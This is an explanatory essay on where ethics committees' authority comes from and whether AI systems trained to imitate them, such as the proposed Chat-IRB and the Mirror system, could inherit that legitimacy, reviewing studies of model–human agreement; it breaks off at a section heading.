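# Whether an AI system can inherit the legitimacy of a human ethics committee

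## What ethics committees do and where their authority comes from

An ethics committee is a standing group that an institution or public body appoints to judge or advise on moral questions in particular cases. Hospitals consult their committees when doctors and relatives cannot agree whether to keep a dying patient on a ventilator. University researchers need a committee's approval before they may try a new drug on volunteers. A committee's verdict is its recommendation or decision in a particular case.

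Researchers have proposed and built AI systems that produce verdicts by learning from committees' past decisions or simulating a committee's discussion (imitation systems). Such a system might come to agree with a real committee most of the time. Whether people would then have the same reasons to defer to it depends on why anyone should defer to a committee. That question is less settled than the presence of committees in nearly every American hospital would suggest.

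### Clinical committees and research committees

A clinical ethics committee advises on the care of patients. *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman, 1995) describes a body that drafts hospital policy on matters such as resuscitation, teaches staff and families about ethics, and consults on the treatment of particular patients. Only the consulting produces judgments about particular patients, and it is the committee's most controversial work because some doctors see no need for it. The hospital appoints the committee. *Clinical Ethics* (Dougherty, 1995) reports that the authorisation can come from the medical staff, the governing board or the administration.

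In most places, ethics committees' recommendations are not binding. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions*, an opinion in its code of medical ethics, describes committees as advisers and educators rather than decision makers. Under this opinion, patients, doctors and administrators need not accept a recommendation, though doctors who depart from one should explain why.

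A research ethics committee has far more power, because research on human participants cannot start without its approval. In the United States, where it is called an institutional review board (IRB), federal regulations (published online in the eCFR) let it approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. The board can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University or hospital officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has turned down. The board can therefore veto research but cannot make it happen.

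### How committees came by their powers

The committee usually regarded as the forerunner of the hospital ethics committee made binding decisions about who would live. Around 1960 Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine in Seattle, devised a plastic tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that an artificial kidney could clean the blood twice a week for years. Far more people were dying of kidney failure than the new centre at Swedish Hospital could treat. Alexander (1962) described in *Life* magazine how the centre chose its patients. Physicians first screened out candidates who were unsuitable for the treatment. A committee of seven (a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon) then chose among the rest, of whom about one in four could have a place. The doctors told the members that there were no guidelines, so they wrote their own list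 of factors, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, education, occupation and future potential. In one meeting that Alexander reconstructed, they took an hour and a half to choose two patients out of five, and discussed one man's churchgoing and how likely another man's wife was to remarry if he died.

Scribner's colleagues had asked the trustees of the county medical society to appoint the seven members, on the principle that society as a whole, not doctors alone, should carry the burden of choice. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, writes instead that Scribner appointed them himself. In both accounts, only people within medicine chose the members who were to represent the public. After the press reported the committee's criteria, critics called it the "God Committee" and accused it of ranking patients by social worth. The Los Angeles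 Times (1991) later listed wives, unmarried people, people of colour and anyone slightly eccentric as those who stood to lose. Aulisio still credits Scribner with recognising that medical knowledge could determine who needed dialysis but not who should get it.

Hospital ethics committees got their legal start from a New Jersey Supreme Court case, *In Re Quinlan* (1976). In April 1975 friends found Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, unconscious, and she remained in a vegetative state on a respirator. Her parents asked for the respirator to be removed, but her doctors and the hospital refused because they regarded removal as a form of murder. The court ruled for the parents and made her father her guardian. It also took up a suggestion by Karen Teel, a paediatrician. Teel had written that doctors were making moral judgements that they sometimes had neither the training nor the legal right to make,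 and that a committee of physicians, social workers, attorneys and theologians could share the responsibility.

Under the order, if the family agreed and the attending physicians concluded that Karen had no reasonable possibility of returning to a conscious state, they were to consult the hospital's ethics committee. If the committee agreed with that prognosis, the doctors could withdraw the respirator and nobody involved would face civil or criminal liability. The judges reasoned that a committee would spread responsibility, as an appeal court does by sitting with several judges, and would screen out cases in which a relative or a doctor had unworthy motives. They thought that going to court every time would be hopelessly cumbersome and would intrude on medicine's own field. They expected society and the courts to accept decisions of this kind.

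These reasons do not fit well with the question the court gave the committee, which was whether a patient would wake. That is a question for neurologists, and theologians can add little to it. New Jersey's version therefore became a "prognosis committee" with only neurologists and neurosurgeons on it, as Annas and Grodin (2016) recount in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*. No other state let a committee's agreement confer immunity. Looking back after fifty years, Olick (2026) attributes the ruling's importance to the principle that patients and families should have the say near the end of life. *Quinlan* is weak support for the idea that courts have entrusted moral decisions to committees, because it gave one kind of committee legal power over a medical question in one state.

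Aulisio puts the share of US hospitals with an ethics committee at about 1 per cent in the early 1980s, over 60 per cent by the end of that decade and over 90 per cent by the late 1990s. Relias Media's *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* reports a more recent survey that found a healthcare ethics programme in 97 per cent of hospitals. Committees spread without proof that they judge well. In 1983 a presidential commission viewed them favourably but wanted more study of their outcomes before anyone recommended their adoption, and in 1990 Congress dropped a plan to require them because, Heitman writes, they were new and nobody knew how effective they were. The final incentive was an accreditation rule that, from January 1992, required hospitals seeking accreditation, and with it Medicare payments, to have some mechanism for considering ethical issues in patient care. The rule left the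 form and powers of that mechanism open. Statutes that require clinical committees remain rare; Pope names Israel, Norway and Singapore among the few countries that have them.

Research review, by contrast, got its mandate from a legislature. In 1972 the *New York Times* exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed untreated syphilis for decades in African American men whom it had deceived. The National Research Act created the IRB two years later. Annas and Grodin explain why research in particular called for an independent check. A doctor who treats a patient owes that patient loyalty, whereas a researcher is after knowledge that will benefit others, and may come to use the patient as a means to it. American law has been warier of committees with a veto over treatment. Some hospitals used to require that a committee of physicians concur before any abortion,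 and in *Doe v. Bolton* (1973) the US Supreme Court struck such a requirement down as an interference with the woman and her doctor. (The Court has since withdrawn the constitutional right to abortion itself.)

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that affect others, which is different from making the correct ones. The minister on the Seattle committee doubted that he had this right, even though the correct choice had seemed quite clear to him in each case. He told Alexander that he felt forced into "decisions I had no right to make".

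Accuracy does not guarantee legitimacy, or the reverse. A stranger who walks onto a ward and correctly judges that a ventilator should be turned off has no authority to do it, while a properly constituted research board that misjudges a study has still made a decision that counts. Accuracy is also hard to establish in ethics. Dougherty remarks that there is no independent standard of right and wrong against which to measure a committee's advice. People who cannot check whether a decision is correct have more reason to ask who made it and how.

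A decision is fair when it treats like cases alike and favours nobody for the wrong reasons. At their first meeting, the Seattle members seriously discussed drawing straws. On most views, a lottery would have been fairer than comparing incomes and church attendance, but it would not have shown that these seven people were entitled to hold one.

Expertise also does not entitle someone to decide. US rules let an IRB invite specialists to help with a difficult study but do not let them vote, so the person who understands the science best may have no part in the decision. The Seattle banker voted even though he freely admitted that he had no idea how a kidney works.

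The remaining possible source of authority is public acceptance. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people believe that a decision-maker is entitled to decide, and it can change quickly. The Seattle committee worked quietly for about a year, then met heavy criticism once newspapers and magazines described it, although its members, appointment and criteria had not changed. It is unclear from the publicity alone whether the committee had lacked legitimacy all along or its critics were mistaken. When the New Jersey judges predicted that society would accept committee decisions, they were predicting perceived legitimacy, which a committee can have even if it deserves no trust.

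### Advising and deciding

Authority to advise is easily confused with authority to decide. People with authority to advise are likely to be right, which gives others a reason to believe them. A good neurologist has this kind of authority about comas. Authority to decide gives others a reason to comply even if they disagree. If an IRB rejects a study, the researcher must not run it, even if she is convinced that the board misread it. If the board had only authority to advise, her better knowledge of the subject might be reason enough to go ahead.

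People gain authority to advise by being reliable and lose it by being wrong, but authority to decide more often comes with an office. Legitimacy is role-based in the sense that a person or body has it by holding an office under that office's rules, regardless of personal wisdom. Under the federal rules for IRBs, for example, a member with a conflicting interest in a study may provide information about it but otherwise takes no part in the review, even though the conflict does not make her any less wise. A single experienced reviewer designated by the chair can approve certain low-risk studies alone, but only the board, using its full review procedure, can reject a study.

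An office has no more authority than its creator had the right to give it. Congress created the IRB, and anyone who accepts that Congress may regulate research has a reason to accept the board's refusals. A hospital creates its clinical ethics committee under its own by-laws, which is enough for the committee to give advice. It is much less clear that the committee could bind a patient's family, who never agreed to the by-laws and did not choose the hospital's governors. The Seattle members also held an office, under rules they had largely written themselves, and the minister was troubled by whether anyone could grant such an office.

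In practice, a clinical committee's advice carries more weight than its formal status implies. Annas and Grodin, who have sat on such committees, report that some physicians find it extremely difficult to go against one, since a doctor who does so and whose patient fares worse could face a lawsuit. Dougherty observes that a doctor who rejects the advice takes on a burden of proof. Chevrolet and Ricou note in *Hospital Clinical Ethics Committees* that some ethicists and clinicians think the whole activity usurps the physician's authority. Some services avoid the problem by making a recommendation optional. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) studies a German university hospital that works this way. The physicians' reports are experience rather than measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. Fear of a lawsuit would give a doctor a motive to comply even if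 the committee were incompetent, so such compliance is no evidence that the committee has authority to decide.

### Four supposed sources of authority

The rules and the literature point mainly to membership, deliberation, accountability and the possibility of appeal to explain why a committee should have more standing than its members have individually.

An ethics committee has members from different professions and backgrounds, including someone from outside the institution. This mix is meant to keep any one group's assumptions from going unnoticed and, in the words of the IRB regulations, "to promote respect for its advice and counsel". The members discuss their reasons with one another before they reach a verdict. Teel hoped this deliberation would force doctors to explore every option for a patient.

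Accountability means having to explain a verdict to someone who can question it and impose consequences. It is meant to deter carelessness and bias. Appeal means that an affected person can ask for a verdict to be reconsidered by someone able to change it. It is intended to allow mistakes to be corrected and to give the person who loses some recourse.

Magelssen and Bærøe (2019), in *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?*, divide legitimacy differently, into epistemic, procedural and political. These concern, roughly, the knowledge behind a decision, the process that led to it and its standing in the wider political order. Epistemic legitimacy is close to authority to advise. The other two bear more on authority to decide, and so do accountability and appeal, because a body whose decisions are final needs more checking than an adviser whom everyone may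 ignore. The Seattle committee's decisions were final, so by this measure it needed the stronger checks. It had a fairly mixed membership and it deliberated, but its members were anonymous, it did not at first approach the candidates for information, and Alexander's account mentions no appeal.

### A case at the bedside

Suppose a man of seventy has been unconscious on a ventilator for five weeks after a cardiac arrest. He left no written instructions. His daughter, who decides for him under local law, wants ventilation continued. She says he was devout and would never have agreed to give up. His clinicians think ventilation is futile and want to stop it.

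The details are invented but the situation is common. In *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*, a study of 236 such patients at one centre, 84.3 per cent lacked the capacity to make their own decisions. Hospital staff surveyed in *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* said their reasons for calling an ethics service included conflict, limits on life-sustaining treatment and doubt about who should speak for the patient. Annas and Grodin find that one of the most likely reasons for a call is now a family's demand for treatment that clinicians no longer think beneficial, the reverse of the *Quinlan* dispute.

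The attending physician refers the case. At many hospitals a nurse could have done so, though some committees take requests only from physicians. The daughter probably could have too, if she had known the committee existed, but Heitman reports that most patients and relatives do not. Since a full committee may meet only once a month, one or two members come first. They read the chart, see the patient, and talk to the daughter and the staff separately. Often a case needs nothing more, because much of what looks like moral conflict is poor communication. Here they learn that two doctors had given the daughter different accounts of her father's chances. A joint meeting clears that up, but she still wants ventilation continued.

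So the full committee convenes. The physician presents the prognosis, a neurologist from outside the treating team confirms it, and a nurse describes the patient's daily care. The daughter also speaks. Some committees would not have let her, and critics of closed meetings call that exclusion a denial of due process. Relatives who are invited may still feel intimidated by a table of hospital authorities. After she and the clinicians leave, the members deliberate in private.

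They have to answer two questions that people tend to merge when they call treatment "futile". The first is whether the man has any real prospect of waking. The committee can claim authority to advise on this, provided it has listened to the right specialists. The second is whether life on a ventilator without that prospect is worth continuing, given what he believed. The neurologist knows no more about this than the chaplain does, and the daughter may know more about her father's view of it than anyone else involved.

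The committee recommends one more week of ventilation and a second neurological examination. If nothing has changed by then, it recommends withdrawing the ventilator and keeping the patient comfortable. The chair explains this to the daughter and the physician, and a note of the recommendation and its reasons goes into the patient's chart.

The committee's recommendation is formally advice, and the physician may follow all, part or none of it. If the daughter rejects it, she can ask for another doctor or hospital, and her father's physician should help arrange the transfer if one is possible. She can also go to court. Heitman cites professional guidelines under which doctors have no duty to give treatment that has no chance of benefit, but also two court rulings that appeared to grant patients a right to treatment their hospitals considered futile. Texas has a statutory procedure for such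 disputes, in which the committee's finding carries legal force. If no other hospital will take the father and the daughter cannot pay for a lawyer, the committee's advice may in effect determine whether the ventilator stays on.

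## How AI systems are trained to imitate ethics committees, and how closely they match human judgement

An AI system that imitated the committee in the ventilator case would need to learn from many such cases. Few are available from clinical committees, because the reasons for a recommendation go into the patient's chart, where outsiders cannot read them. Research ethics committees, by contrast, work largely on paper. They receive a written protocol (the plan of a study), send the researchers questions about it and issue a decision letter. Perhaps for that reason, two of the most detailed designs for an imitation system copy research committees.

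The first attempts to train AI systems on examples of moral judgement used the judgements of crowds. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online. Delphi was a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It was trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements, many of them by crowd workers, and answered typed questions with verdicts such as "it's wrong". Other researchers trained models on choices between two options. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers show people pairs of options, such as two patients who need the same kidney, record whom they choose, and fit a model that predicts the choices. The people in these datasets had no official role and never met to discuss a case. Newer designs instead use a committee's own files or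 the texts its members study.

### Chat-IRB: learning from a board's own files

In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose that IRBs should have their own language models. They have not built one, and they call for pilot studies. They argue that IRBs are slow, understaffed and inconsistent, and that many lack a searchable record of past decisions. Without one, a board cannot easily check how it treated similar studies in the past.

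The first step in their plan is to gather past protocols with consent forms and advertisements, the board's queries to researchers, its decision letters and its meeting minutes. The institution adds its policies, the relevant law and the literature on research ethics, then checks the collection for bias and confidential material. Next, it chooses an existing general model to build on. A small model with openly available weights can run on the institution's own servers, which keeps unpublished protocols in-house.

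The next step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of texts to adjust the numerical weights that determine its output. Porsdam Mann and colleagues divide fine-tuning into two stages. The model first trains on the general law, guidance and literature of research review, after which it could serve any board. It then trains on one institution's policies and past decisions, so that its output follows that board's language and habits of judgement.

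Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using thousands of documents, but nobody can later look up which document led to a particular answer, so the plan adds retrieval. Software converts each past decision, policy and guideline into a list of numbers that represents its content (an embedding). When a new protocol arrives, the software finds the stored documents with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model along with the protocol. Committee members can then see which precedents the model received, and staff can add new rules to the store without retraining the model.

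Before the board uses the model, evaluators compare its reasoning and recommendations with the board's decisions in similar past cases. They continue this after deployment. Whenever the board departs from the model's draft, the difference becomes training data.

Once deployed, the model would screen applications for gaps and suggest whether each study should be exempt from review, get expedited review or go to the full board. It would also draft a report that cites precedents and tentatively weighs risks against benefits. During meetings, it could answer members' questions or warn them when a decision they are about to make departs from their earlier ones. People would still make the difficult judgement calls and final decisions.

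That division of labour is not clean, because the review route determines how many people examine a study. A screening mistake could keep a risky study from the full board. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves worry that members may defer to a fluent draft, which would also weaken the retraining loop. The final decision would match the model's draft because members had read it first, and the audit would count the match as evidence of accuracy. Only members who decide before seeing the draft can check it independently.

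The proposal also argues that training the model on past reviews partly answers the objection that a machine has no empathy, because those reviews contain examples of human empathy and judgement. But the files contain only what members wrote down, including the board's blind spots. The proposal concedes that if a board has seldom reviewed research on some group of people, the model may learn to overlook that group.

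### Mirror: rules and a simulated committee

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system called *Mirror*. Most of them work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and one belongs to the ethics committee of its Zhongshan Hospital. Mirror is built around EthicsLLM, a fairly small language model that they made by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on 41,218 items, each consisting of a question, a passage of reasoning and an answer.

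Books supplied 21,743 of the items and research papers 13,587, together 86 per cent of the total. Another 4,286 came from regulations and guidelines, and 1,602 from expert consensus statements. None of these categories consists of committee decisions on protocols, so EthicsLLM has mainly learned what committee members might read, and much less about what they decide. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real IRB archives, which record context, argument and local norms more fully, are under-represented.

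A language model also wrote candidate questions for each paragraph of the source texts, and a filtering stage removed duplicates and ambiguous questions. Human annotators approved a sample of model-written reasoning to serve as a pattern. A model that already had the answers then wrote the reasoning for every question, under instructions not to reveal that it had them. This method produces arguments for a known conclusion, whereas a committee reasons before it knows what it will conclude. EthicsLLM also did worse when it reasoned first, answering 69.3 per cent of the team's general ethics questions correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent when it replied directly. Ding and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the style of the generated reasoning and that of the base model.

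Mirror has one mode for expedited review, which covers low-risk studies, and another for full committee review. The expedited mode checks a study against rules that software extracts from regulations. Each rule has four parts: a condition, a responsible party, a word such as "must", and an action. For instance, if the participants are children, the investigator must obtain a guardian's consent. Experts correct the conditions, where most extraction errors occur. When an application file arrives, the system selects every rule that concerns that kind of study and the parties involved. It keeps them all because missing an obligation is worse than checking an unnecessary one. For each rule, it retrieves twenty passages from the file and narrows them to five. EthicsLLM then judges whether the study complies and gives a reason that cites the passages.

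Ding and colleagues tested this mode on 100 real, de-identified dossiers in which experts had marked the broken rules. Mirror found about 94% of the marked violations (a recall of 0.94), and roughly one in four of its alarms was false (a precision of 0.76). OpenAI's general model GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.15 and a precision of 0.22 unaided, which rose to 0.63 and 0.68 with Mirror's rules and retrieved passages. The unmodified Qwen3-8B had a recall of 0.55 with the same help, so both the rulebook and the fine-tuning contributed.

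These are good scores for finding broken rules, but they are weak evidence of how well Mirror would match a committee's verdicts. A committee may approve a study that breaks a rule after asking for a small correction, or reject one that breaks none. The experts marked violations, and Ding and colleagues did not compare Mirror's output with any committee's decisions on the same dossiers. Most of the dossiers were also for fairly standard life-science studies, with few of the high-risk trials on which committees might be expected to disagree.

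The committee mode is closer to what people imagine an artificial ethics committee to be. Mirror creates a software agent for each kind of expertise that Chinese regulations of 2023 require on a real committee: an ethics reviewer, a life scientist, a doctor, a lawyer, a specialist in the field of the study and a "social representative" from outside the institution. Each agent is a language model instructed to play its role. The software assigns the agents' genders at random, but it is doubtful that such characters represent anyone. A secretary agent organises the proceedings, and another agent plays the principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the study.

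The expert agents first examine the proposal separately under ten headings, including consent, risk, data protection and conflicts of interest. The relevant expert then debates each concern with the simulated investigator, who may clarify the plan, defend it or offer a safeguard. If the expert accepts the reply, the concern is provisionally resolved. After a limited number of rounds, the secretary combines the unresolved concerns into a report that attributes each to its field, recommends changes and records any disagreements that remain.

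At this stage, each expert exchanges messages only with the investigator and not with the other experts, which is one reason to hesitate before calling the process deliberation. The simulated investigator also has only the dossier to draw on, without the real researcher's knowledge. It may be unable to resolve an issue that the researcher might have settled easily, or it may invent a reassuring answer that closes an issue prematurely.

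Mirror was not scored in this mode. Since IRBs do not publish records of their deliberations, senior ethics experts invented ten proposals raising difficulties that no explicit rule covers, and experts compared Mirror's reports with those of two general models. Ding and colleagues describe two of the ten cases. In a family study of a hereditary disease, Mirror identified the risk that genetic tests would reveal that a man was not a child's biological father, while the general models identified only consent, privacy and data security issues. In a trial of a traditional herbal formula, Mirror identified the need for evidence on the toxicity of each ingredient. A human committee would probably have welcomed both points. But no human committee reviewed the ten proposals, so the test does not show whether Mirror would have reached a committee's conclusions.

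### What the training rewards

Both designs depend on fine-tuning, and its objective determines what kind of copy comes out. For EthicsLLM, Ding and colleagues used the standard one, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log P_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

There are N items. In item i, x is the question and y is the recorded answer, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). P is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1 and a large negative number when the probability is small, so the loss L is low if the model gave high probabilities to the recorded tokens. Training adjusts the weights to lower L.

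The formula contains no term for whether an answer is right, so the model lowers its loss by reproducing even the bad decisions in the record. The formula also sums over every token. If a decision letter has 300 tokens and only one carries the verdict, the other 299 terms reward matching the board's phrasing. A model can therefore make good progress by learning the board's writing style before it learns to reach the same decisions.

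A further problem concerns disagreement among members. Suppose a nine-member board approves one study by nine votes to none and another by five to four. Both letters say "approved", and a model that trains on the letters receives the same label twice. Compare two models, one that gives "approve" a probability of 5/9 (about 0.56) and one that gives it 0.99. These are their losses, in natural logarithms, under two ways of keeping the record:

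| What the record holds | Loss at 0.56 | Loss at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0, as "approve" | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 5–4, as "approve" | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 5–4, as vote shares | 0.69 | 2.05 |

When the record holds only the label, training pushes the model towards near-certainty in both cases. The last row uses the vote shares as the target, so the loss is −(5/9)log p − (4/9)log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of approval. This loss is lowest when p equals 5/9, and it is about three times as high for a confident answer as for one that matches the split.

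A model could also learn uncertainty from approval labels alone if it saw many nearly identical protocols, some approved and some not, but one board is unlikely to supply enough of them. Vote shares are unnecessary for predicting only the outcome, since a board that always splits five to four in favour always approves. They matter if the model is supposed to tell its user that four of nine members thought the study should not go ahead. US regulations require an IRB's minutes to record the numbers for, against and abstaining, so a board that followed the Chat-IRB plan could recover vote shares from them, but a clinical committee that works by consensus would have no such numbers.

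### How far models agree with one another

Researchers have measured agreement among models more often than agreement between models and committees, because comparing models doesn't require a committee. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research ethics and public health. They presented each dilemma three times to five general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and required a yes or no answer to a proposed action. On the 59 dilemmas that all five answered, pairs of models gave the same answer 79.0 per cent of the time.

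Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when models agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On average, two models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. The models answered "no" more often than "yes", and at their rates two unrelated sets of answers would match about 53 per cent of the time. The corrected score is therefore (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.55, which researchers usually call moderate. All five models agreed on 32 of the 59 dilemmas. One small, older model, Llama-3-8B, caused much of the disagreement. It answered "yes" only 17 per cent of the time, against 39 to 44 per cent for the others, and was the lone dissenter in 13 of the 19 cases that split four to one.

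Agreement was lowest on research ethics, the field that Chat-IRB and Mirror are meant for, with 60.0 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.18. This result is based on only nine dilemmas, and the confidence interval for kappa runs from below zero to 0.41, so it justifies further study but not a firm conclusion. Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared the reasons models gave when they agreed, and found that the main justifications differed materially in two of seven unanimous refusals.

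The audit had no reference answers, so it measures only whether models agree with one another, and they could agree on something that most ethicists would reject. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, with room for almost none of the detail that the daughter, the nurse and the neurologist gave the committee in the ventilator case. Nobody on the team that wrote them had formal training in ethics. Newer models have since replaced the ones the audit tested, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the same method could be used on the new models.

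### Agreement with physicians

Most comparisons with human judgement use doctors, who are easier to recruit than committees. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a Mayo Clinic study, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. They compared three models' answers with the majority view of five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, who answered separately. ChatGPT matched the majority in 27 cases, LLaMA in 26 and Gemini in 22, with kappas of 0.32, 0.14 and 0. A kappa of 0 means that Gemini did no better than chance. The physicians agreed well with one another (0.77), and so did the models (0.73), so the models shared a tendency that differed from the physicians'.

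Mugu and colleagues then revised the prompts until they could not remove any more disagreements. Kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, about the same as agreement among the physicians. But the researchers tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases they used for the final score, and they reported no test on new cases. Scores can improve under those conditions without the models understanding patient autonomy any better.

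In one of their examples, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, a teacher brings her to hospital, and the fracture needs surgery that is not an emergency. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini said yes, because surgery was in the girl's interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed". Gemini said no, because a guardian had to consent. The second answer is better, but the refined question already mentioned consent, which was the issue. People who bring a case to an ethics committee often do not know what the issue is, and part of the committee's work is to find it.

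A larger comparison found much less agreement among physicians. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) had three models write 1,248 multiple-choice questions from the headings of a professional ethics manual. Twelve physicians from several countries each answered about a tenth of them. Two physicians gave the same answer 55.9 per cent of the time, about as often as a physician and a model did (57.9 per cent). Two models gave the same answer 76.8 per cent of the time.

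Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' consistency might make them useful consultants, though they allow that the physicians' differences may reflect equally defensible values. Consistency is weak evidence of good judgement, because models that learned from much the same text would tend to give the same answers whether or not the answers were good, and in this study the models had also written the questions. The preprint tested models from 2024. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) covers twelve newer ones, but it also surveyed individual physicians, who chose between two recommendations in hypothetical cases. None of these studies measures what a committee adds, because a physician who answers alone has no colleague to point out what she has missed.

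### Who gets the kidney

Researchers studying kidney allocation have asked ordinary people to decide, as the Seattle committee did, which of two patients should have the only treatment available. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the same pairs of patients that people had judged in earlier studies. When one patient had every advantage and over 90 per cent of people chose him, the models nearly always did too. On pairs that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often disagreed with the human majority. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to the time a patient had already waited.

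The models also underrepresented minority choices. Across 14 pairs, people went against the majority choice 17.3 per cent of the time, while repeated runs of each model departed from that model's usual choice between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin toss as an option, the models rarely took it and people used it much more. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with one model, even though one person would also vary less, because an institution would consult the same model repeatedly and everyone affected would get that model's answer.

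The researchers also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best one, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent. A decision tree, a simple statistical model with no language ability, reached 77.6 per cent on the same data, so the language model's training on a wide range of text gave it no advantage on this task. No model could have reached 100 per cent, because the prompt describes the two patients but not the person choosing between them. When two people choose differently for the same pair, the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

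In a version of the data that included coin tosses, fine-tuned models began to use them roughly as often as people did, but mostly on the wrong decisions. More than 60 per cent of their tosses fell on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the decisions where the person had tossed. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that training may have to match the whole distribution of human choices. Vote shares would serve the same purpose for the five-to-four board.

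Even a full set of choices may record unsettled opinions. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about such pairs of patients. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they lacked confidence in their judgements, some because they wanted more information about the patients. Systems that learn from recorded choices generally treat preferences as stable. A committee meets partly because its members are expected to change their minds, and its final verdict does not show who did so or why.

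### One real proposal

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with a real committee. The study used a real proposal, about 1,700 words long, for research that would collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which young girls promote beauty products. An IRB had already approved the proposal as exempt. Two experienced ethicists reviewed it independently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times.

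One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, but they had only three in common: bias in the data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. All ten machine reports covered those three. This match is less impressive because the instructions listed privacy and vulnerable populations among the topics to consider, along with scientific validity, which is close to bias in the data. The ethicists had much the same list. No machine report covered whether the project counted as research on human subjects, which was in doubt because it used only public videos. One ethicist raised this question, which an IRB has to settle before deciding how to review a study.

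Hey and colleagues asked for issues and suggestions, and none of the twelve reviews gave a verdict. They note that a good review may find many issues or none. The IRB allowed the project to proceed even though each ethicist and each model had raised at least five points. A system could therefore reproduce an ethicist's list of concerns without indicating what a committee would decide.

Researchers have also tested models in the role of an ethics committee. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early study in which four general models each found several of the ethical issues in seven case studies but missed important ones. Ding and colleagues judge that models have shown some initial usefulness in such studies, on a narrow set of tasks. Neither the work on Chat-IRB and Mirror nor any of the agreement studies above compares an AI system's verdicts with those of a working committee over a series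 of real cases.

### How far committees agree with one another

Such a comparison would need to allow for disagreement between committees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report wide variation in how IRBs interpret the same regulations and judge risk, with some sending a study to the full board when others would treat a very similar one as exempt. The clearest evidence comes from studies that submitted one protocol to many boards. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) describes seeking approval for a single low-risk study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites granted this, 31 required review by the full board, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky.

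Two of those sites picked at random would have chosen the same route about 56 per cent of the time. A perfect copy of one full-review board would have matched 30 of the other 42 sites. It would have differed from the remaining 12 because the original board did, so a low score against other committees does not by itself show that a copy is bad.

High raw agreement can also be misleading. Only one of the 43 sites rejected the study, so a program that approved every protocol without reading it would have disagreed with only that site. A program that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, even when its raw agreement is high.

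Differences between boards also affect the choice of which committee to copy. A model trained on one board's files may make that board more consistent over time, but it will preserve the differences between boards, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect for social and behavioural studies, where the risks are harder to quantify. Training on many boards' files together would smooth out those differences, so the model's verdict on a contested study would be a kind of average and might not match that of any contributing board.

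A fair test of an imitation system would therefore use a second human committee as the baseline. Researchers would give the same new protocols to board A, board B and an AI copy of board A, without letting any of them see the others' verdicts. If the copy agreed with A about as often as B did, it would be about as close to A as another committee is. If the copy agreed with A more often than B did, it would have learned something particular to A, which might be A's knowledge of local conditions or A's prejudices.

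## Whether a committee's authority passes to a system that copies it

Suppose a copy of board A passed that test and a hospital wanted to use it. The hospital could give four arguments for doing so: the copy is nearly as accurate as the board, the board has authorised it, people trust its verdicts, or the board would have said the same thing. Some of these arguments, if they worked, would show only that the system is worth listening to, while others would show that people are obliged to comply with it.

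### Accuracy

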